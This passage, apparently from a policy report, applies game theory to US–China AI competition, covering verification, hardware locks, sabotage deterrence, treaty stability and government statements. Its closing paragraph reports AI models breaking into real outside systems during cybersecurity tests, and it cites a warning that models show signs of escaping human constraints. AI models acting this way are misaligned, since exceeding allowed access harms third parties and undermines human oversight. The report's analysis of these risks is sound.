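In the RAND model, whether this is right depends on the game. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt accelerating is worth 1.6 and the harm, c, is 2, so each state needs 80 percent confidence in the other to hold back. If constant talk of a race lowers both states' confidence from 85 to 75 percent, they will race when they would otherwise have held back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma they would have raced anyway. The talk could also turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma by persuading governments that the winner takes everything. If accelerating then seemed to be worth 2.4, more than the harm, no amount of trust would be enough for them to hold back.

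Some of the people promoting the idea of an AI race have other reasons to do so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. A Lawfare article quotes a lobbyist who used the race to argue against state-by-state AI rules. The article objects that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals. Both would make being first worth less than the word "race" suggests.

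This is good evidence that companies promote the idea, but it doesn't show that the United States and China would have held back without it. A leader also couldn't end the race just by refusing to use the word, because a state that planned to keep racing would have the same reason to stop talking about it.

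## Watching, enforcing and threatening

A government that doubts what its rival says will want better evidence, which inspectors could provide. If each state could see what the other was building, it could respond to cheating as soon as the cheating began, without relying on trust. States could have inspected most weapons this way, yet they have rarely agreed to limit them.

### Why states refuse inspectors

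In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because inspectors see too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, can't be the whole answer, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival look.

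In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. The watcher always notices a finished weapon and notices an unfinished one with probability τ. Avoiding an arms race saves the two states S, which the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. A state that arms successfully ends up better off by G than one that is caught. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the state complies if

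[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

For example, if S is 10, G is 80 and k is 1, the watcher must be able to catch about a quarter of unfinished attempts when λ is 5 percent, and two-thirds when λ is 10 percent. A weapon that a state can build twice as fast may therefore need much more intrusive inspection.

A state would also refuse inspection that revealed so much that the watcher would rather attack it than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough for the watcher and safe enough for the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off between thoroughness and safety, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. That result assumes that a state can make only modest progress between observations, which might not be true if its AI was improving itself.

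Iraq shows how the trade-off can lead to war. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the lack of proof as a sign of concealment and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to keep Germany weak, while Britain feared that inspections would expose British weaknesses. The most successful treaty of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise limited weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

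Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, but the arms races in them account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off can also ease. Vaynman argues in a later book that social unrest or a change of leader can lead states that had expected deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

### Why AI may be the worst case

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapon technologies by how widely armies and economies use them and how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions.

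| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements can work with limited inspection |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: inspections must be intrusive, but states can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

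They expect AI to fall into the bottom-right cell, which they call the "dead zone". An inspector might have to read a system's code to learn whether it was military, and the code could reveal a lot about other weapons and commercial products.

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but inspecting a general-purpose AI model could reveal its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it.

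Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizable. Members could put verifiable digital marks in military systems, run the systems on special chips or confine them to separate networks. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe point out that policy has separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in silos hardened to survive an attack while the space rockets still stood above ground, so anyone could tell them apart.

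The cartel would do little about the dangers that most AI agreements are meant to address. A civilian laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence while complying with every rule about military AI. Marks are also easy to leave off, so an inspector who found an unmarked system would still have to work out what it was for. States have least reason to race when a secret lead would be short and small and being first to AGI would not let a state eliminate its rivals, and Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that the cartel is possible only under those conditions.

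Their 2023 article suggests limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. A ban on certain cyberattacks, for instance, wouldn't require anyone to inspect code. But states could respond only after the damage, which might be acceptable for a cyberattack but would be far too late for a loss of control.

### Counting chips and data centers

A treaty could limit AI development by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, so it wouldn't have to separate military from civilian AI. Under such a treaty, inspectors would first have to find the chips.

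Coe and Vaynman compare two nuclear bans. A ban on producing the material for bombs is fairly easy to check because the plants are large, few and slow. A ban on turning the material into bombs is much harder to check because a state could do the work quickly at any of its military bases. Large AI data centers look more like the plants, which suggests that limits on them would be easier to check than a ban on assembling bombs. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months.

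Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful about controlling hardware. They write that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need specialized factories, and they cite DeepSeek's success despite American limits on chip sales. That success doesn't show that a country could hide a giant data center. But chips are harder to count than buildings, as shown by the very wide range in Epoch AI's estimate of how many were smuggled into China.

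In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and large data centers. National intelligence agencies would look for anything missing from it. But a registry doesn't show what the chips are doing, and better algorithms could eventually make even small training runs dangerous. Inspectors would then have to look inside the data centers, and the trade-off would return.

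Aarne and Petrie propose putting a second "guard" processor alongside each AI chip. It could report whether the chip had followed agreed rules, or stop the chip from breaking them, ideally without revealing the developer's code. This would weaken the trade-off if it worked, but the technology is still a proposal, and rivals would have to trust the device. They have some reason for distrust, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build its own guard processor, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results.

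Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Sampling is therefore better at exposing a large secret training program than at preventing theft, since one compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a finished model.

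### When cheating would still pay

Aarne and Petrie also model whether the prospect of discovery would be enough to deter a state from cheating. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. If one cheats and the other notices, both abandon the agreement and race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the cheat wins with probability w, and winning is worth V. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

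V(1 − p)w < 1.

A state thus gains from cheating when the head start outweighs the danger it creates. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, V is 1.5 and p is 10 percent, so a state would cheat only if its chance of winning, w, were above 74 percent. Faster detection shortens the cheat's head start, which keeps w closer to 50 percent. The table shows how the limit on w changes with V and p.

| Value of winning (V) | Limit on w if p is 10% | Limit on w if p is 30% |
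|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

In the bottom row, both limits are below 50 percent. Two equal states would cheat there even if each was sure the other would notice immediately, so no inspection system could make the agreement hold.

Aarne and Petrie wrongly state that cooperation is stable for any value of w once p exceeds 1/V. Their own inequality puts the threshold at 1 − 1/V, so if V is 3, the probability of catastrophe must exceed 67 percent, not 33 percent. They also acknowledge that losing to a rival is probably better than catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5, the limit in their main example would fall from 74 to about 61 percent.

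The same inequality shows whether a leading state would join in the first place. With the values from Aarne and Petrie's main example, a state with an 80 percent chance of winning would not join, although they write that joining may make sense even for such a state. Racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above one in six, or if the laggard offered concessions worth more than 0.08. The laggard could make such concessions and still do better than by racing, which is worth only 0.27 to it.

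Aarne and Petrie then compare two kinds of agreement. Under a **verification-based agreement**, chips report violations but don't prevent them. Each state can respond quickly to cheating, so w stays near one-half. But both states have large stocks of unrestricted chips and could switch all of them to forbidden work at once if the agreement collapsed. The resulting race could be extremely dangerous. The prospect of such a race might deter cheating, but the race would also make any failure of the agreement worse.

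Under a **ruleset-based agreement**, the chips themselves block forbidden work. Cheating is harder, but a state that found a way around the lock would race against a rival whose chips were still locked. If that raised w to 90 percent, cheating would be worth 1.2 in the main example, and the agreement would be unstable. A lock that makes cheating harder could therefore make states less willing to sign. The risk depends heavily on how the lock fails. If a state has to tamper with chips one by one, it gains its advantage slowly, but a flaw in the software could let it unlock all its chips in a short time.

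### Terms for leaving

A government may also hesitate to sign an agreement that it can't leave. Finke expects this to matter more for AI than in most policy areas, because governments may quickly revise their views of its risks and benefits. His survey of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment found none with a definition of success that would end the treaty. They mostly set rules for withdrawal instead. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, for example, let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002.

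Each way of ending an AI agreement has a drawback. A treaty with no exit would bind governments even if their views changed. A council of experts could judge when development had become safe, but governments might disagree with its judgment, and Finke thinks that possibility would make them less likely to join. A fixed end date is simple to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A known end date also weakens the threat of future retaliation that supports cooperation in repeated games.

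Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A state could leave earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke bases the notice period on how fast someone outside the agreement could build a large data center.

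In Aarne and Petrie's model, open withdrawal is less dangerous than cheating because the other side learns of it immediately. A state with no lead gains little by announcing that it will race, but a state that already has an 80 percent chance of winning doesn't need surprise. An easy exit may persuade such a leader to sign while making the agreement worth less to the state that is behind, which has to plan for the leader's withdrawal.

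Finke also assumes that no signatory could shut down another's AI development, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be a damaged reputation. That is a weak deterrent if a state could gain lasting superiority by breaking it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a much harsher penalty in 2025. They argued that any state trying to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which explains the idea, suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers if China came close to superintelligence, and that China or Russia would respond the same way to an American project.

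The threat of sabotage can change a Prisoner's Dilemma as a treaty penalty would. In the first table in this report, a state gets 4 by defecting alone and 3 from mutual cooperation. If successful sabotage would cut the 4 to 1, and the rival has more than a one in three chance of succeeding, defecting alone is worth less than 3 on average. A state also has less to fear from holding back alone, because it can still stop its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see another benefit in that states in a race want to slow each other down, and when both can do so, both programs advance more slowly.

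*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates two claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI) that critics often confuse. The first is a prediction that the United States will not build ASI alone, because China would sabotage the attempt for fear of being disempowered, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The second is a recommendation that the two countries advance slowly together while each remains able to sabotage the other.

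The prediction holds only if China believes, in time to act, that it is about to lose its independence. That is less likely if AI improves in the many small steps that Mazarr describes. Washington would also have to take the threat seriously. A laggard's threat may be easier to believe than a leader's. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. If each side destroyed the other's best data center, the leader would usually lose more, so the prospect of retaliation in kind may not deter the laggard.

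Mueller adds that covert attacks are even harder to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish. But an attack small enough to conceal may do less damage. The United States could therefore face frequent minor sabotage that slows its projects without stopping them and gives it a reason to retaliate.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes increasingly severe attacks, from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centers or chip supply chains. The standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. The report notes that states could deliberately increase both abilities. But a government would then have to leave its most valuable industry open to attack. Mueller doubts this would be easy in the United States, where the targets are numerous and belong to several private companies.

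Governments are more likely to protect their data centers than to leave them exposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This would make an attack less tempting but also weaken the threat that MAIM relies on.

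### Whether threats can replace an agreement

MAIM is supposed to work mostly through threats, with little actual sabotage. Root reaches a gloomier result in his June 2026 RAND study. He begins with a single Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a first strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each intensifies competition, even repeated play, which often helps cooperation. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology.

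This is much like the effect of shared harm in the earlier models. In the payoffs used above, a state gains 1 by sabotaging a cooperative rival, so it would stop if sabotage added a danger that lowered its payoff by more than 1. It's less clear that sabotage would add to the danger. An attack could reduce the danger, at least for a while, by delaying an unsafe system, or increase it by driving the victim to work in secret and make up for lost time.

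Threats and agreements can also interfere with each other. Inspectors who visit a data center could learn about its power supply, networks and guards, which would help a saboteur. A state that expects sabotage therefore has the same reason to refuse inspections that Iraq had. A registry reveals less than a visit, since the location of a large data center is hard to keep secret anyway. Chips that report only whether they have complied with the rules might reveal even less.

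An agreement could also make sabotage less likely. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were behind in AI regularly ended up in direct conflict with the leader. One reason given was that no treaty protected their autonomy once a rival had transformative AI, so they saw the rival's use of it as a threat to their existence.

The version of MAIM that IAPS calls normative already assumes much of what an agreement would contain. To advance slowly together, the United States and China would need a shared idea of how fast is too fast and which projects could provoke an attack. Otherwise a government might cross a line it didn't know about, or attack a project that its rival considered harmless. Sabotage could replace a treaty's penalties, but the two governments would still have to negotiate the rules.

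## Third states, companies and domestic politics

Even if the United States and China agreed on rules for AI, a third country could ignore them, and domestic companies could press either government to drop them. Most of the models described so far leave out both problems because they have two players and treat each state as a single decision-maker. Economists who study environmental treaties have worked for decades on the problem of countries that stay outside an agreement, since every country gains from a cleaner atmosphere whether or not it helps pay for it.

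### Why treaties stay small

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that international law expects states to keep the treaties they sign but doesn't oblige them to sign any. He therefore assumes that every member of a treaty complies, and asks how many countries would join.

A treaty is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

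In one of Barrett's examples, each of five identical countries can cooperate by giving up 4 to provide every country, including itself, with a benefit of 3. A country that cooperated alone would lose 1 overall, so no country cooperates on its own. The members of a treaty choose whatever is best for them as a group, while outsiders never cooperate.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
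|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 12 |

If the treaty has two members, neither will leave, because the other would then stop cooperating and both would get 0. No outsider will join, since it would get 5 instead of 6. Any larger treaty loses members, because the rest would keep cooperating after one country left. So two countries cooperate, and the five together get 22 when they could have had 55.

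In this model, the stable treaty has just enough members to make cooperating worthwhile for them. If the cost of cooperating rises from 4 to 14, a treaty is worthwhile only with all five countries, so all five join and none leaves, but each gains only 1. Barrett concludes that treaties attract the most members when there is least to gain from them.

Other versions of the model give similar numbers. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and another early paper showed that typically only two or three countries will join. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) derives a maximum of three in a model where each member does more as the treaty grows. The maximum stays at three however large the costs and benefits are, because a country's savings from leaving and its losses from the other members' response change in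 proportion.

Real treaties are often much larger. Some require little, and Harstad notes that modest treaties can attract more members. Others penalize outsiders. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which nearly every country has joined, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. In the five-country example, a member of any treaty with three or more members gains exactly 1 by leaving, so a trade penalty slightly above 1 would keep all five in the treaty, provided each expected the others to join. An exit fee of the same size would discourage members from leaving but wouldn't encourage outsiders to join. The Montreal Protocol was also an easy case, since Barrett thinks every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did.

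### What carries over to AI

If other states' restraint prevents a loss of control over AI, every country benefits, including those that did nothing to help, as in the environmental case. But the countries in Barrett's model are identical, whereas very few countries can build frontier AI. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so a treaty between just those two could do a great deal.

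Outsiders also threaten an AI agreement differently from a pollution agreement, because a single reckless AI project could cancel out everyone else's restraint, while each extra country that cuts pollution helps a little. Suppose three states can build superintelligence, each gives up 4 by holding back, and each gains 12 only if all three hold back. All three will join, because if any one leaves, the agreement becomes worthless to the others and collapses, so no state can benefit from the others' restraint without holding back itself. But if one of the three would give up 13 by holding back, it refuses, and the other two have no reason to continue. They could still pay it the 1 or so it needs to join, since each of them gains 8 from the agreement. An agreement is therefore easier to reach when fewer states are capable of building superintelligence, but any one of those states can block it.

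An outsider that keeps developing AI might gain power over the countries that stop, which doesn't usually happen when an outsider keeps burning coal, so members have more to fear from such an outsider than Barrett's model allows. But members can deny outsiders chips and advanced models, whereas nobody can deny a country the benefits of a repaired ozone layer.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

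Fear of a catastrophe might make penalties unnecessary if states knew exactly what would trigger it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each student in the group. If the group bought too few, each student lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, and then bought their chips in a single round.

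When students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups bought enough. All ten succeeded when they knew the number but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. When the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups pledged about 158 chips on average but bought 77. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the number needed, half of which also didn't know the size of the loss, 16 were certain to suffer the loss and the other four were at least 80 percent likely to.

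This is because a single chip matters much less when the threshold is uncertain. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else has bought a fair share, a student who saves €1 by skipping a chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the risk of that loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student, plus the usual €0.05, so the student won't pay €1 for the chip, even though it is worth €2 to the ten students together. The game is therefore a Stag Hunt when the threshold is known and a Prisoner's Dilemma when it is very uncertain.

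By this reasoning, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges, with ten groups for each.

| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
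| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. In the last three rows, only one group had any chance of escaping, and its chance was 7 percent.

A warning during a group effort can increase contributions if it is precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Each group had to contribute an unknown amount between $0 and $240 or lose 90 percent of its remaining money. Groups that learned halfway through that the amount was between $108 and $132 contributed $124 on average, compared with $101 for groups that got no warning. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, had no significant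 effect. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 that was certain to prevent the loss.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, or can give reliable odds for each possible level. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that not knowing the odds was particularly damaging to cooperation. Finding out where the danger begins may therefore help an agreement more than finding out exactly how bad a disaster would be. A treaty can set its own limit that inspectors could check, such as a cap on computing power. But governments would know that the cap was a guess and that going slightly over it would probably be harmless, so the treaty would still need penalties.

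The experiments may be too pessimistic for AI in one respect. The range of uncertainty under which groups can cooperate grows in proportion to the loss. The theory predicts that groups could have cooperated even with a range of 100 to 200 if each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15. A government that took human extinction seriously might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty. However, a state that keeps developing AI might gain lasting power over others, which no student could do by buying fewer chips.

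### What states outside the race can do

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy their models. Such a jurisdiction can't regulate a model while a company is building it. The paper cites one critic, Leicht, who argues that using these jurisdictions' domestic laws to restrain frontier development was always a marginal strategy and is now counterproductive.

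**Withholding chips.** Some of these countries have a stronger tool because they make things that AI developers need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch them. Two Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for the memory these chips need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce the most advanced AI hardware. This is its response to the objection that countries outside such an agreement would carry on developing AI.

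This argument is convincing for weak outsiders. They would gain little by staying out, since they couldn't reach the frontier soon, and they would lose access to chips. It doesn't explain why the United States and China would join. Most companies that design AI chips are American, so a coalition without the United States would have much less control over the chip supply.

A supplier acting alone would also find it hard to restrain a superpower. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their governments' negotiations over chip exports, and concluded that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage on its own. A supplier can also lose its leverage by using it. After Japan restricted exports to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own supply (Bennett School, 2026).

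**Demanding a share.** Suppliers may care more about access to AI than about slowing it down. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its two most advanced models, less than two weeks after the company announced it was extending access to the stronger one to institutions in 15 partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) advise middle powers to look for points in the supply chain that give them enough leverage to make Washington reluctant to cut off access again. They think this leverage would matter most if AI advanced quickly and the best models stayed far ahead of cheap alternatives. But a country that supplies chips in return for access has a reason to keep the race going, and its leverage protects its share of the benefits without reducing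 the risk of an accident.

**Joining a coalition.** A coalition can also form to help one side. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip supplies, had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Its members have tied some of their leverage to the United States. Middle powers could instead form their own coalition and threaten trade penalties against any country that raced to develop AI, including the superpowers. The United States or China could then offer members separate deals to leave, so the coalition would be internally stable only if staying was worth more to each member than the best deal it was offered.

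A country could also profit by hosting companies that do what a treaty forbids elsewhere. Large AI projects are already going abroad, such as the Stargate data center under construction in Abu Dhabi (Chatham House, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, 2026). The host would receive the investment, while every country would share the danger. MIRI's proposed agreement would require members to track their chips, including any that outsiders use remotely, and would forbid members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere. It would also encourage countries to join by offering members computing power for safe uses and banning imports of AI services from non-members. These measures would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a dangerous project needed, although MIRI thinks a country with few chips would take many years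 to catch up that way. Each additional project would matter because more teams usually mean more risk in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

### When a country's interest isn't its leader's

Harstad assumes that each government does what is best for its country, but he calls political forces such as elections essential in the real world and leaves them to a separate work. These forces matter for AI because the people who decide how fast to develop it don't bear all the consequences. MIRI points out that companies stand to make huge profits by moving closer to superintelligence but would not have to pay for the damage if it killed everyone.

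In the running example from the RAND model, first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and the shared harm of haste is 3. A state that accelerates while its rival stays cautious has a 70 percent chance of being first. Suppose the country's leader expects to leave office before half of the harm occurs, and so counts the harm as 1.5. A company receives a tenth of the country's gains but bears only a hundredth of the harm.

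| | If the country stays cautious | If it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 6 | 4.6 |
| Leader | 6 | 6.1 |
| Company | 0.6 | 0.73 |

Caution is better for the country, but both the leader and the company prefer to accelerate. If the rival's leader has the same incentives, both countries accelerate and each gets 3, half of what mutual caution would have given it. The leaders are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though their countries are in a Stag Hunt. Evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough to make caution the better choice for each country, but its leader would still accelerate unless there were penalties for doing so.

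Politics can also favor limits. A president who expected to be blamed for an AI accident might count the harm as more than 3, and voters who disliked AI could reward a leader for slowing it down. The result depends on what would happen before the next election, and a slowdown would probably hurt growth and jobs sooner than it would prevent a disaster.

A government could change the company's incentives by making it pay for harm. In the example, the company would prefer caution if it bore more than about 5 percent of the damage. But no court can collect more than a company owns, and the worst accidents might leave no court to collect anything. A fine for accelerating would work better because the government could collect it before any disaster, and in the example it would only have to exceed 0.13.

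Companies have reason to oppose such rules, particularly if foreign competitors don't face them. MIRI expects that companies losing business to less careful foreign rivals will lobby their governments against joining an agreement.

Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, goes further and argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules for AI. The American order to Anthropic in June suggests otherwise, since the government was able to restrict a leading company's models within days. Companies probably have more power to shape what governments want than to defy them. A rival therefore can't judge whether a country will keep an agreement only from what the country would gain. In the example, it should expect the leader to accelerate, even though caution would be better for the country.

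## What governments have said and done, set against the models

Governments don't publish how much they would value winning an AI race or how badly they fear losing control of AI, so rivals have to infer both from what governments say, spend and sign. Statements are weak evidence, because governments have reasons both to exaggerate their fear and to hide it. Spending is better evidence because it costs money, but private companies pay for most of the large American data centers, so that spending mostly reflects what investors expect to earn. A signature is good evidence only if the agreement requires the signer to give something up.

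Actions are harder to fake than statements, but several beliefs can lead to the same action. A government may race to develop AI because it wants to win, because it doubts that AI is dangerous, or because it fears the danger but expects its rival to race anyway.

### What being first appears to be worth

American officials say openly that they want to lead in AI. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House said the country was in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The website menu on the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release about his November trip to China, lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's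 name for all AI, however capable.

The American limits on chip sales are better evidence because imposing them has downsides for the United States. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The limits cost American companies sales, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted them among the threats to a fragile détente. A government that thought second place was nearly as good as first would have little reason to accept the lost sales and the risk to the détente.

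But a cautious government might restrict chips too. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a larger lead gives the leader more room to slow down, so a government could widen its lead in order to slow down later and work on safety. It could also want to keep chips from a rival's army, or to have something to bargain with. How Washington uses its lead would be better evidence of its beliefs than its efforts to keep that lead.

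A common argument holds that Beijing cares less about building the most advanced system than about using AI widely. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. If the argument is right, China may think second place is worth almost as much as first, as Mueller suggested.

There are good reasons for doubt. China is short of advanced chips, and a government that couldn't reach the frontier would emphasize wide use however much it valued the frontier. Wide use can also help a country get ahead, since in Sytsma's simulations it makes the AI itself better. In its 2017 AI plan, the Chinese government said it aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

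Even if China cares less about being first, its conduct might not show it. Suppose that in the RAND model the United States values first place at 10 and second place at 2, while China values them at 10 and 9. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm of 1, and a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of beating a hasty one. If both were cautious, China would gain only 0.2 by accelerating, which is less than the harm, so it would hold back. The United States would gain 1.6, so it accelerates. China then suffers the harm whatever it does, and it accelerates too, because accelerating is worth 8.5 to it and caution is worth 8.3. An observer who saw both countries racing might conclude that both badly wanted to win.

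### Whether governments fear an accident more than they did

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories, who included the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration is good evidence that both governments were willing to call the risk real. But it didn't require them to limit anything, so a rival could learn little from it about how much either would give up to avoid that risk.

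Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived harm has been rising, which in their model would move states toward a pause. Much of their evidence is opinion polls and open letters from experts, which show that the public and many researchers are worried. But the harm in the model is what a government expects to suffer. The public's fear affects that number only if leaders come to share it or expect to lose votes over it.

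Official statements have been less steady. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, the United States declined to sign the closing statement, which covered much besides safety. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". So the American government sounded less worried than it had at Bletchley, while experts were publishing more warnings.

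In 2026, ABC News reports, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at 10 percent. Under Papenhausen's formula, a risk that high would deter a state from building alone if it feared catastrophe much more than it valued winning. In September, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that their companies were slowing down. Trump played down the need to slow down that same month.

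Chinese officials have sounded more alarmed. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi*, so the essay probably wasn't aimed only at Washington. But it is only one essay, and China has not announced a slowdown.

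A government that is behind also gains by persuading the country in the lead to be careful. Chinese leaders would therefore have reason to talk about danger even if they weren't very afraid of it. American leaders are tempted to play down the danger, because admitting to great fear could weaken their bargaining position.

Governments also reacted to real incidents. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

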